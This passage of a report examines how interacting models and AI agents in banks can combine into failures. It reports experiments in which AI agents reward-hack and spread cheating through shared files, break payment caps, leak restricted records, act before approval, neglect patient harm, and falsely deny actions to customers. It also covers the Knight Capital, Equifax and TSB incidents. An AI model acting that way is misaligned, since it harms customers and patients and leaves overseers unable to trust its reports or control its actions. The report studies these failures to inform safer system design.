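Improving an upstream model can widen any of these gaps. Upstream error grows when the upstream team's measure of success doesn't match what the downstream model needs. Suppose an income model is typically wrong by £500 for high earners and £50 for low earners, and a new version is wrong by £200 and £100. If the groups are the same size, the average error falls from £275 to £150. But high earners pass the affordability check anyway, while low earners are often close to the limit, so the bank makes more wrong decisions, and retraining the downstream model can't restore the detail lost in the new version.

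Downstream approximation error grows when the downstream model is too simple to use the upstream model's better output. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a downstream model that can separate two groups of points only with a straight line. When the upstream model places the points more accurately, a straight line can no longer separate them. A fixed affordability rule is the extreme case because it has only one possible version. The £200 example is an instance of this type of error.

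Downstream estimation error grows when the downstream team has too few examples to learn from the new output. If a document model starts sorting jobs into 40 types instead of four, a fraud team with 200 confirmed frauds goes from about 50 examples per type to about five.

### Two upstream models that no longer fit

When a downstream model takes input from two upstream models, Wu and colleagues split the upstream error further. One part, the compatibility error, arises because the best version of one upstream model depends on what the other does. Improving one can therefore leave it badly matched with the other.

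Correcting one model can make a system less accurate if its errors had been cancelling another model's. Suppose the second bank's income and spending models both count transfers between customers' own accounts, so both estimates are too high. Half the customers transfer £400 a month and the rest transfer nothing. The surplus is right for all of them because the errors cancel. If the bank removes the transfers from the income estimate alone, a retrained downstream model can add back the average of £200. It will then understate the surplus by £200 for customers who make transfers and overstate it by £200 for those who don't. Retraining cannot do better for everyone unless other data show who makes transfers.

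Sound models can also make a faulty system when two of them become too similar. Suppose a bank receives ten forged applications. One fraud model catches six and another catches five, with two in common, so together they catch nine. A new version of the first model catches seven, including all five that the second catches. The first model has improved, but the pair now catches only seven. Retraining the final decision step cannot find the other three from these two outputs, because neither model flags them.

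Research on language models suggests that this second danger is real. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A bank that upgrades two models to the best available versions may therefore lose some of the benefit of having two.

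Adding more models may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer did not always win the vote.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of forecasting models. If k models are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is equivalent to averaging k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent models. For three models this gives about 1.2, slightly below the paper's figure of 1.3. None of these three studies concerns credit models, which learn from different data and might differ more.

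### The car and pedestrian experiment

Wu and colleagues tested their theory on the kind of software a self-driving car might use. An upstream model compares images from two cameras and estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the two images. Nearby objects shift more, so a fixed program can turn the shifts into a three-dimensional map. Two downstream models then use the map to detect cars and pedestrians.

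The researchers trained the old upstream model to minimise distance error and the new one to minimise disparity error. They judged both on disparity error, which averaged 1.28 for the old model and 1.21 for the new one. They then trained two designs of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each model's output. The table shows average precision in three dimensions, a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms.

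| Detection task | Detector | Old upstream model | New upstream model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians | Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians | Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, after training only on nearby ones | Point-RCNN | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, after training only on nearby ones | Frustum PointNet | 44.10 | 46.14 |

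Car detection got slightly worse with both designs, probably because the new upstream model was better within 20 metres but worse beyond that, and most cars were fairly far away. This is upstream error, because the measure of success gave too much weight to the wrong part of the scene. The drop was only about one point, and the experiment used one dataset, so little can be concluded from its size.

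The pedestrian result is larger and more surprising. Point-RCNN lost almost seven points, even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new upstream model was better. Frustum PointNet held steady on this measure but lost about two points when the researchers scored it from a bird's-eye view. Both detectors had trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the distant examples had become noisier, which probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like.

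When the researchers trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, both did better with the new upstream model than with the old one. But Point-RCNN only recovered to 34.20, about what it had scored with the old upstream model and the full training data. A bank may likewise find that retraining in the usual way is not enough, and that the downstream team has to change what it trains on.

The new upstream model was "better" only because the researchers picked disparity as the measure. But an upstream team always has to pick some measure, and with many downstream users it can't pick one that suits them all.

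### How often improvements backfire

Wu and colleagues show that self-defeating improvements can happen. They also say that upstream improvements often help downstream models, and later evidence supports this. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, studied systems that make several language-model calls in sequence. Their method picks the best model for each call, assuming that better parts generally make a better whole. Across six tasks, it beat using the best single model for every call by 5 to 70 percentage points.

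They acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold, and one of their tasks comes close to an improvement deadlock. The first call had to find a question in a table and the second to answer it. With five models to choose from, there were 25 combinations. When GPT-4o mini handled both calls, replacing it in only one did not raise the score, but using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the second gave perfect accuracy. These models are now old and the task was artificial, but the same logic would apply to newer models.

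This complicates the advice to test whole chains, because a bank that accepts a new model only if final decisions improve might reject the first of two changes that work well together. But if the bank tests each model only on its own, it might approve the £200 correction. The bank needs both tests, and someone with the authority to approve two changes as a pair.

Wu and colleagues left open whether making an upstream model fairer could make a downstream model less fair. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) examines a related case, in which developers adapt an upstream model that already meets a fairness requirement. They can undo that requirement, but they may then do worse on their own goals. Their downstream model is built from the upstream one, though, whereas a downstream model in a bank usually just receives the upstream model's output. The original question, which is important for lenders, is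 still largely unanswered.

### Loans that never happen

Lending has feedback loops, unlike the graphs in *Fixes That Fail*. Refused applicants produce no repayment data, so a credit model's decisions partly determine the data available to train later models. Sculley and colleagues call this a direct feedback loop. A review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), warns that over several rounds of training, some groups' share of the data can shrink and, in extreme cases, disappear.

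Real lending records can have large gaps. *Hidden Tails* (2026) analysed 390,644 applications that LendingClub, a US lending platform, received in 2012. Of these, 53,367 became loans. None of the 180,903 applications with credit scores below 660 became a loan, so the records contain no evidence of how such applicants would have repaid.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications for consumer credit. Of those borrowers, 169 (4.2%) defaulted. Nobody knows how many of the other 5,780 would have defaulted, so the default rate among all applicants could in principle be anywhere from 1.7% to 61%. Lenders try to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved using a method called reject inference. The paper argues that the bank's data cannot establish what the method is supposed to correct.

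*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a simple example of how far a model can go wrong. In it, every applicant would repay, and 90% belong to group A and 10% to group B. The model has a single parameter, θ, which cannot be negative. It scores group B at θ and group A at −θ, and the lender accepts anyone who scores zero or more.

With data on everyone, the best θ is zero, and the lender accepts all applicants. If the lender starts with any positive θ, it accepts only group B. Everyone it accepts repays, so retraining raises θ to the highest value allowed, even though the applicants have not changed. The model becomes maximally confident while refusing nine out of ten good customers. A real credit model is more flexible than this one, but it can also appear successful because it has no repayment data on the applicants it refused.

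The usual performance figures may hide the problem. In *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025) simulated a bank that repeatedly retrained its model on the customers it had accepted. Accuracy fell slightly, but precision and recall improved. These are two common measures of how well a model identifies the cases it is meant to find, so an observer would probably have concluded that the model was getting better, even as the data became less representative.

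*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reached a less pessimistic conclusion about training. In its simulation, a model trained only on accepted applicants improved as data accumulated, though it stayed worse than one trained on all applicants. Testing was the bigger problem. When the model was tested on past borrowers, it seemed to approve bad risks 1.4% of the time, but the true figure among new applicants was about 21%. Most of the simulated applicants were bad risks, so a typical bank would probably see a smaller gap.

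The study also used data from Monedo, a lender that had approved some loans at random, to check its methods against a representative sample of applicants. Correcting the training data reduced the share of bad loans only from 23.9% to 22.1%. Correcting the test made a much larger difference to how accurately the lender could judge its models. A separate validator who tests a credit model on past borrowers may therefore approve it based on a result that overstates its performance.

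The loop can also run through several models. At the porter's bank, the fraud model rejects honest people with irregular pay, so the bank never learns how they would have repaid. When the data-science team next retrains a credit model, the training data will include few such borrowers. The credit model may then rate them badly, and correcting the fraud model would not supply the missing records.

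Other checks can bias learning in the opposite direction. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a credit-pipeline experiment in which analysts review every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones. If a batch contained 20 false alarms and 20 missed problems, they would see all the false alarms and, on average, one missed problem. A system that learned from these reviews would tend to become too lenient. The experiment therefore tests each proposed change on a separate set of cases before accepting it.

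A bank would get better evidence on whether its refusals are right if it approved a few of the applicants it would normally refuse, chosen at random. The porter's bank declines 200 people a month. If it lent £8,000 each to ten of them and three defaulted, it could lose up to £24,000. It could also hardly justify including people who cannot afford the repayments.

### Evidence from inside banks

The sources read contain no documented case of a bank whose individually sound models combined to cause harm. The German bank and Monedo come closest, but their records show what lenders fail to learn from refused applicants, not how several models interact. The remaining evidence comes from engineers' experience, mathematics, simulations and experiments on other kinds of system.

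Such cases may be rare. They may also be hard to find, because refused applicants seldom learn why, each team's tests look normal, and banks have little incentive to publish their mistakes. A bank could begin to settle the question from its own records by checking whether final decisions got better or worse after each past update that improved a model's own score.

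## How groups of AI agents behave in experiments

AI agents give a bank's components new ways to affect one another. Besides passing on a number, as a predictive model does, an agent can read another agent's file, ask it a question or leave a problem for it to fix. Researchers have begun to test these interactions in groups of agents built on language models. All of their experiments use simulated work, and none took place in a working bank.

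Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, sort interactions by their type of feedback. In the simplest type, effects run only from the parts to the whole, while in the others the whole also changes how the parts behave, through one or more loops. The study describes five patterns: herding, collusion without agreement, chaotic markets, signals that agents invent among themselves, and an unofficial "social score" that emerges from welfare systems. The last comes closest to the case of the hospital porter with irregular pay. These are scenarios about power grids and welfare, so they show what might happen but not how often.

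### Errors that need no conversation

Some failures in the experiments could occur in any sequence of components. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents to write financial reports. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated ratios, the third wrote the text and the fourth reviewed it. Each saw only the previous agent's output. They planted 346 wrong figures after the first step and asked another language model to flag suspicious claims. It caught 72% of the wrong figures at that point but only 51% in the final report.

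A loan file could go wrong in the same way. If one agent misread the porter's monthly income as £2,400 instead of £2,100, a second would calculate repayments as 23% of income, and a third might write that the loan was comfortably affordable. A reviewer would then see a plausible conclusion without the payslip needed to check it.

When Singh and Pawar added an automatic check after every step, 16% of the wrong figures survived, compared with 58% when they checked only at the end. The comparison gives early checks an advantage, because the final check could detect an error but no later agent could correct it. *OrchestraBench* (2026), a test of similar chains, acknowledges that its errors spread partly by design, since each step uses the previous step's value. These results mostly extend the known problem of faults in chains of predictive models, although a wrong number is harder to spot once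 an agent has turned it into prose.

### When nobody checks the whole

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine. In the team, a manager agent split the work into eight parts, one for each coder. All nine agents ran on the same model and shared a folder but could not message one another.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

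Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, about 35 with two other models, and no more than about 5 with the two least capable models. But on a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A bank could not have predicted a team's behaviour on one task from its behaviour on the other.

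Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They had another language model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. The table shows how many percentage points more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team. The last column shows how much of that advantage remains after adjusting statistically for testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

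| Arrangement | Advantage over the ordinary team | Advantage after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. Appointing one led agents to test the complete program. The safety document, a specification the manager wrote before dividing the work, did not increase testing, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts. Only the combination of safety lead and safety document worked reliably across models. Group chats and mutual review did not work reliably, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems.

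The explanation is plausible but not settled. The model that labelled the runs was given the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All five models came from Anthropic.

The ordinary team had no way to converse, so conversation cannot have caused the gap. A chain of predictive models would not show this gap, because a pricing model cannot detect the problems that an agent might overlook. An agent that would have tested the whole program on its own may test only its assigned part when it works in a team.

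### One agent for everyone, or one each

The agents in *Aligning AI Teams* shared a goal, while *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people. It compared one agent serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. The 77 scenarios covered a shared computing budget, a queue for releasing software, a fully booked clinic, and group orders and bookings. The table gives results for two of the five models when team agents could message each other.

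| Setting and measure | Model | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue: value of released software, as a share of the best possible | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
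| | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

With group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes of failure varied by setting. In the budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had it in view in only 47–67% of cases. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged. Giving one lead agent sole control of checkout did not help with group orders, although having a lead did help in the budget setting.

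The effect of messages between agents depended on the setting. Without them, Opus 5 teams achieved only 7% of the best possible result in the budget setting. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, they did better without direct messages (81%, compared with 70% with messages, in the runs that allow a comparison).

A bank's departments could compete in the same way if each had its own agent. Suppose a fraud agent and a lending agent both send difficult cases to the same ten clerks. Each could reasonably mark its own cases as urgent, and the clerks might never reach the most important ones. A single agent could rank all the cases, but it would need to see both departments' files, which the bank may have separated on purpose. In the experiments, the single agent could always see everyone's information, so some of its advantage came from knowing more rather than from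 avoiding coordination.

### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents pick up bad behaviour from one another. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told the agents to report if a task was impossible and forbade them to tailor their code to the test. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

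When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, with each entry labelled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats did not stop all the copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. The rejected code still showed them a way to pass the test. Handing the work to a new agent worked better. On a new problem with an empty file, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those who had seen no cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time.

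Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. No labels showed whether the system had accepted the code. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but to only 12% when they gave warnings.

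On another problem, agents cheated in none of their 3,055 submissions, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task. Seeing neighbours cheat was also not the only cause. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did when the file was empty. The smaller experiments, in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw, are therefore better evidence that exposure causes cheating than the comparison between 44% and 2%.

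Behaviour also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so a bank cannot use the results to estimate how often cheating would start on its own in other work.

A shared file was enough for the cheat to spread between agents, and a chat message from the cheater endorsing it made no difference. But the agents had to be able to read one another's work and choose how to do their own, which a credit-scoring model cannot do. Vaid's experiments don't measure financial harm, so they can't be used to estimate Nagaraj and Lee's multiplier.

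A bank's case files could serve as the shared record. Suppose an agent cannot close a loan file until it attaches proof of income, but the old system checks only that an attachment exists. If one agent attaches a blank page and the system accepts it, other agents that use finished files as examples could learn to do the same. Every file would look complete, and no one would have broken into the system.

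### Committees that discuss a decision

In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025), Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues at Visa's Featurespace lab had groups of three different language models discuss whether bank customers were high credit risks, or whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. One measure of bias was the gap in accuracy between decisions about men and women.

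In one group, each of the three models had a gap of about 11 percentage points when working alone, but the group's gap was 13 to 14 points. Another group had a smaller gap than any of its members. In the credit tests, the typical group reduced a member's accuracy gap by about 8%, but the gap grew by 45% or more in one comparison in twenty.

The income test covered only 488 people, so chance could account for a change of two or three points. Percentage changes also look large when a model starts with almost no gap. The researchers did not compare the discussions with a vote among the same three models without discussion, so the change might have come from combining three opinions rather than from the conversation. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers gave some agents biased instructions and also found changes in outcomes that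 individual agents' behaviour did not explain.

AI agents can treat people unequally even when outcomes are similar. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated hiring committees reviewing CVs that differed only in details such as a career gap. The agents expressed more suspicion of candidates with a gap and made more sceptical requests for investigation, but there was no large difference in hiring. Nobody carried out those requests in the experiment, whereas the porter's bank did send its extra requests to the applicant. A similar pattern among lending agents could therefore change decisions as well as create extra work for applicants.

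### Roles, limits and approvals in a bank

Banks differ from most of these settings because their agents have fixed roles and limited permissions, people approve important actions, and old systems slow the work down. A few experiments include some of these features, but many tests of banking agents examine one agent at a time. For example, *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on mortgage applications, and *FraudBench* (2026) tested four agents separately on 107 fraud tasks.

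In *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), fixed roles and limits did not stop AI agents from paying customers more than allowed. In one of the simulated companies, five customer-service agents could each pay compensation up to their own limit, and a finance agent reviewed larger requests. A separate cap applied to each customer's total compensation. The agents could look up earlier payments, but they still broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs, including at least one run with each of the ten models.

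This failure can happen without conversation or AI. If the cap is $40 and three ordinary programs may each pay $15, the customer can receive $45. The test also did not include a single agent handling all the payments, so it does not show that dividing the work made things worse. After the researchers changed the workflow, none of 20 new runs with one model broke the cap. A bank can get the same protection by making the payment system enforce the total, if its engineers can change that system.

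Permissions were harder to preserve when one agent asked another for help. In a second test, a user without access to certain records asked one agent a question, and that agent passed it to a specialist agent with wider access. Restricted information reached the user in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have asked what the user was allowed to see, but it never did. The failure depended on the exchange between agents. A bank that checks only whether each agent has permission to open a file would miss this failure, so requests passed between agents need to include the original user's permissions.

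Later steps can also catch mistakes. In a test about whether a company had approved a discount, wrong information appeared during handoffs in 96 runs, but the workflow stopped it from reaching the customer in 60 of them.

Approval steps have had mixed results. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four mid-sized models in a simulated retail bank with a written manual. Adding a second agent to approve each action and message before it took effect cut the share of cases with a rule violation from 9.6% to 6.4%, without increasing refusals of legitimate requests. This reviewer may have done better than those in *Aligning AI Teams* because it compared each action with explicit rules and could block it. But it didn't improve decisions about the 14-day period for withdrawing from a loan, probably because it ran on the same model as the first agent and made the same mistakes with dates.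 A short conventional program would check those decisions better.

In 26% of the violations, the agent told the customer that it had not done something it had just done, so conversation records would have been unreliable evidence for a human reviewer. Huyut warns that the scripted customer replies may have encouraged these false denials, so the exact share is uncertain.

Agents may also act before a person has approved the action. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested agents on 50 banking tasks, some of which required approval from simulated employees. Some agents made payments while approval was pending, and some charged fees twice. An instruction to wait therefore gives less protection than a payment system that blocks payments without a recorded approval. None of these experiments tested how carefully real employees would check hundreds of requests a day.

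Relying on a ban on messages between agents would also be a mistake. Lawrence Wan's caution about agents that communicate is sensible, and a ban would have prevented the leak of restricted records. But sepsis teams without messages still neglected the program as a whole, and cheating spread through a shared file. A bank would also need to control what agents can read and make one agent, or preferably a person, responsible for the final result.

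If agents saw one another's finished work only after the bank's overnight jobs had run, three further rounds of copying would take three days instead of minutes, giving staff a chance to intervene. But the delay would also make an agent more likely to place an order or approve a loan before it had received the latest message.

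## Does old infrastructure spread faults or contain them?

Old infrastructure might contain faults because it is slow, or spread them because its connections are poorly understood. Overnight jobs, for example, could slow the spread of bad behaviour between agents, but they often run on code that few people still understand. In *US has cyber attack time bomb, says ex-White House chief*, Matthews (2026) quotes Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, warning that organisations "may no longer fully understand how all of the components interact".

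The best-documented incidents are failures of ordinary software, and none is known to have involved interacting AI models. At Equifax, conventional credit-scoring models passed the fault on. These incidents provide evidence of how faults travel between components, but they don't show how often AI would cause such faults.

### Knight Capital's unused code

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in conventional software, with no AI or statistical model involved. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the fault back nine years.

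The fault was in a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. The router once had a feature called Power Peg. A counter tracked how many shares Power Peg had traded and stopped it once the customer's order was complete.

| Date | What happened | Why it did no harm yet |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers | No orders used the code |
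| 2005 | Engineers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg | Still no orders used it |
| July 2012 | New code for a stock exchange programme reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on | Knight meant to delete Power Peg from every server |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked | The exchange programme had not started |

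When the programme started on 1 August, seven servers handled its orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused flag switched on Power Peg. Because Power Peg no longer had a working counter, it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete but did not send that information to the router.

The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. It traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others. It lost an average of roughly $10 million per minute. The fault also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

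Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which left Power Peg to handle the incoming orders there as well. Going back to an earlier version, which engineers usually think of as the safe choice, is safe only if the inputs still mean what they meant when that version was in use. Knight had changed the meaning of a flag in its orders, and the old code still used the previous meaning.

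This was a bug rather than emergent behaviour, since nothing would have gone wrong if the technician had updated all eight servers. But testing the new code alone would have found no fault, because the danger came from the combination of the old code, the moved counter and the reused flag. A new flag would probably have prevented the loss, because it would not have activated Power Peg.

Knight had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally kept using data from a weekend disaster-recovery test after the market opened and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could send mistaken orders. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure, SEC official Daniel Hawke said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned. That is good advice, but Knight would also have needed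 to ask what its unused components might do if they were reactivated.

Knight's router was fast, but some of its code had been out of use for nearly a decade. That old code started the fault, and old infrastructure did not slow it down. The SEC warns that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". A bank that puts fast new agents on top of an old core could end up with the same combination of speed and old code.

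### How Equifax's error reached lenders

Equifax is one of the three big US credit reference agencies, and lenders use its scores much as the porter's bank uses its outside credit score. Equifax (2022) acknowledged that a coding fault on an old server it was about to replace had altered some credit scores between 17 March and 6 April 2022. Scores shifted by 25 points or more for fewer than 300,000 consumers.

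The fault was in ordinary software, but it spread through conventional models. A scoring model uses attributes, which are figures that another program calculates from a credit report. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) cites an industry source who gave two examples of attributes that may have been wrong: the number of credit enquiries in the past month and the age of the oldest account. The credit reports stayed correct, so a validator who examined only the reports and the scoring formula would have found no error.

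The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later found that Equifax had put "test code" into live use on a scoring server (*Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*). Equifax agreed to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) without admitting or denying the findings, and paid a $15 million penalty that also covered failures in how it handled consumers' disputes.

Equifax told Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, that the fault might have affected about 12% of scores in that period (*Equifax Coding Error*, 2022). Most of the errors were small. National Mortgage Professional's source said that fewer than 9% of mortgage scores moved by ten points or less, fewer than 3% by 11 to 20 points, and fewer than 1% by more than 20.

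Equifax's newer cloud interface did not protect lenders from the fault, because the calculation behind it still ran on the old server. The credit-report reseller SharperLending told its customers in *Equifax OMS Issue Remediated* that the fault also affected requests sent through the cloud interface.

Evidence for the later steps is uneven:

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The fault changed attributes, and the scoring models turned them into wrong scores | Documented | Equifax's statements and the CFPB order |
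| Lenders received wrong scores and attributes | Documented | The same order |
| Some mortgage prices rested on wrong scores | Documented | Fannie Mae's instructions for repricing loans |
| Some applicants paid higher rates or were refused | Reported in the press | No public count |
| Lenders' own models took in the wrong figures | Inferred | Lenders commonly use scores and attributes as inputs |
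| Lenders later retrained models on the wrong records | Inferred | No lender has described this |

The Wall Street Journal reported that Equifax's faulty scores led to higher interest rates and denied applications, according to CDIA, the credit-reporting industry's trade association. The lenders that received the scores included JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally Financial, according to Singhal (2022), in *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans*. Equifax initially estimated that only a small number of consumers might have received a different decision. That is plausible, because a shift of a few points changes an approval only when the applicant is close to a cut-off, but Equifax had an obvious interest in a low estimate.

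The error would have had less effect at some lenders. US mortgage lenders usually take the middle of three agencies' scores. Suppose a borrower's true scores are 680, 700 and 720, and Equifax's figure comes out 25 points too low. If Equifax's score is the lowest of the three, the middle score stays at 700. If Equifax's is the middle score, it falls to 675 and the lender uses 680 instead of 700. A lender that bought only Equifax's score would use a figure 25 points too low. Using several suppliers does help here, because the other two agencies did not have the fault.

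The inferred retraining step probably had little effect. Three weeks are about 6% of a year, so if 12% of the scores in those weeks were wrong, they would make up about 0.7% of a year's records, which would barely change most credit models. The wrong scores would have done more harm when they were used to make decisions, particularly if they were compared with a fixed cut-off or passed through several models that each reacted to them.

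The mortgage market was slow enough to allow some repairs. Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022) gave lenders instructions for replacing the wrong scores and repricing affected loans. Lenders could correct some of these loans until 31 March 2023, but they did not have to reconsider the original approvals. The letter covered only loans already made, so it offered no remedy to applicants whom lenders had wrongly refused.

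A mortgage often takes weeks to complete, so lenders might have corrected more cases before borrowers signed if they had known about the fault sooner. Equifax fixed it on 6 April, but lenders first heard about it around 20 May, according to National Mortgage Professional's source. For those six weeks, the slow process alone gave nobody a reason to recheck a loan.

### TSB's move away from its old systems

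TSB's failure also involved only software and the computers that ran it. The British bank had been part of Lloyds Banking Group before the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015. In April 2018 it moved its customers to a platform that Sabadell provided. Morgan Lewis' *UK Financial Regulators Levy Nearly £50 Million in Fines* (2022) reports that the data moved successfully, but the platform soon developed problems that disrupted branches as well as telephone, online and mobile banking.

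After TSB's IT migration, up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for several weeks, according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. Norton Rose Fulbright's *IT migration and outsourcing lessons from the latest SMCR enforcement case* attributes the trouble mainly to problems with configuration, capacity and coding. TSB did not return to normal until December 2018.

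An independent review that TSB commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May found that the new system was "neither stable nor complete" (Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration report finds*). The platform ran in two data centres, but the bank tested only one. Sabis, Sabadell's technology company, had recommended testing only one to avoid interrupting cash machines (FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*). TSB accepted that testing both might have revealed the problems in advance. Its former chief executive said the decision to test only one was "kept from me and the rest of the TSB board" (Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report*, 2019).

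TSB moved its systems in stages. IT Europa describes early stages in which it transferred cash machines, card payments, mortgages and the mobile app. Moving in stages normally lowers the risk, but here the success of the early stages made the last and largest one harder to check. The bank had no separate environment for performance tests, so it ran them on computers that already served customers. Tech Monitor quotes the review's finding that the need to protect those services limited what the bank could test.

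The new platform also replaced several old systems from outside suppliers with a single one. A mix of old systems is hard to understand, but it can contain faults without being designed to, because when one system fails the others may keep working. TSB's branches and its telephone, online and mobile services all had problems at the same time. The old systems might have kept some of these services running, although the findings do not establish this.

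The failure also led to a surge in fraud attacks and cost TSB £330 million in total, according to *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019). The FCA fined the bank £29.75 million (*Final Notice*, 2022) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £18.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2022). The PRA's notice dates TSB's breaches from December 2015, more than two years before customers noticed anything. The old systems were still working, which gave TSB time to prepare, but the bank switched before the new platform was ready.

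### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations had outages within a week in November 2026. The explanations they and officials gave all concern software or network equipment:

| Date | Organisation | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix, combined with a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A new router flooded the air traffic network during work to replace copper lines with fibre |
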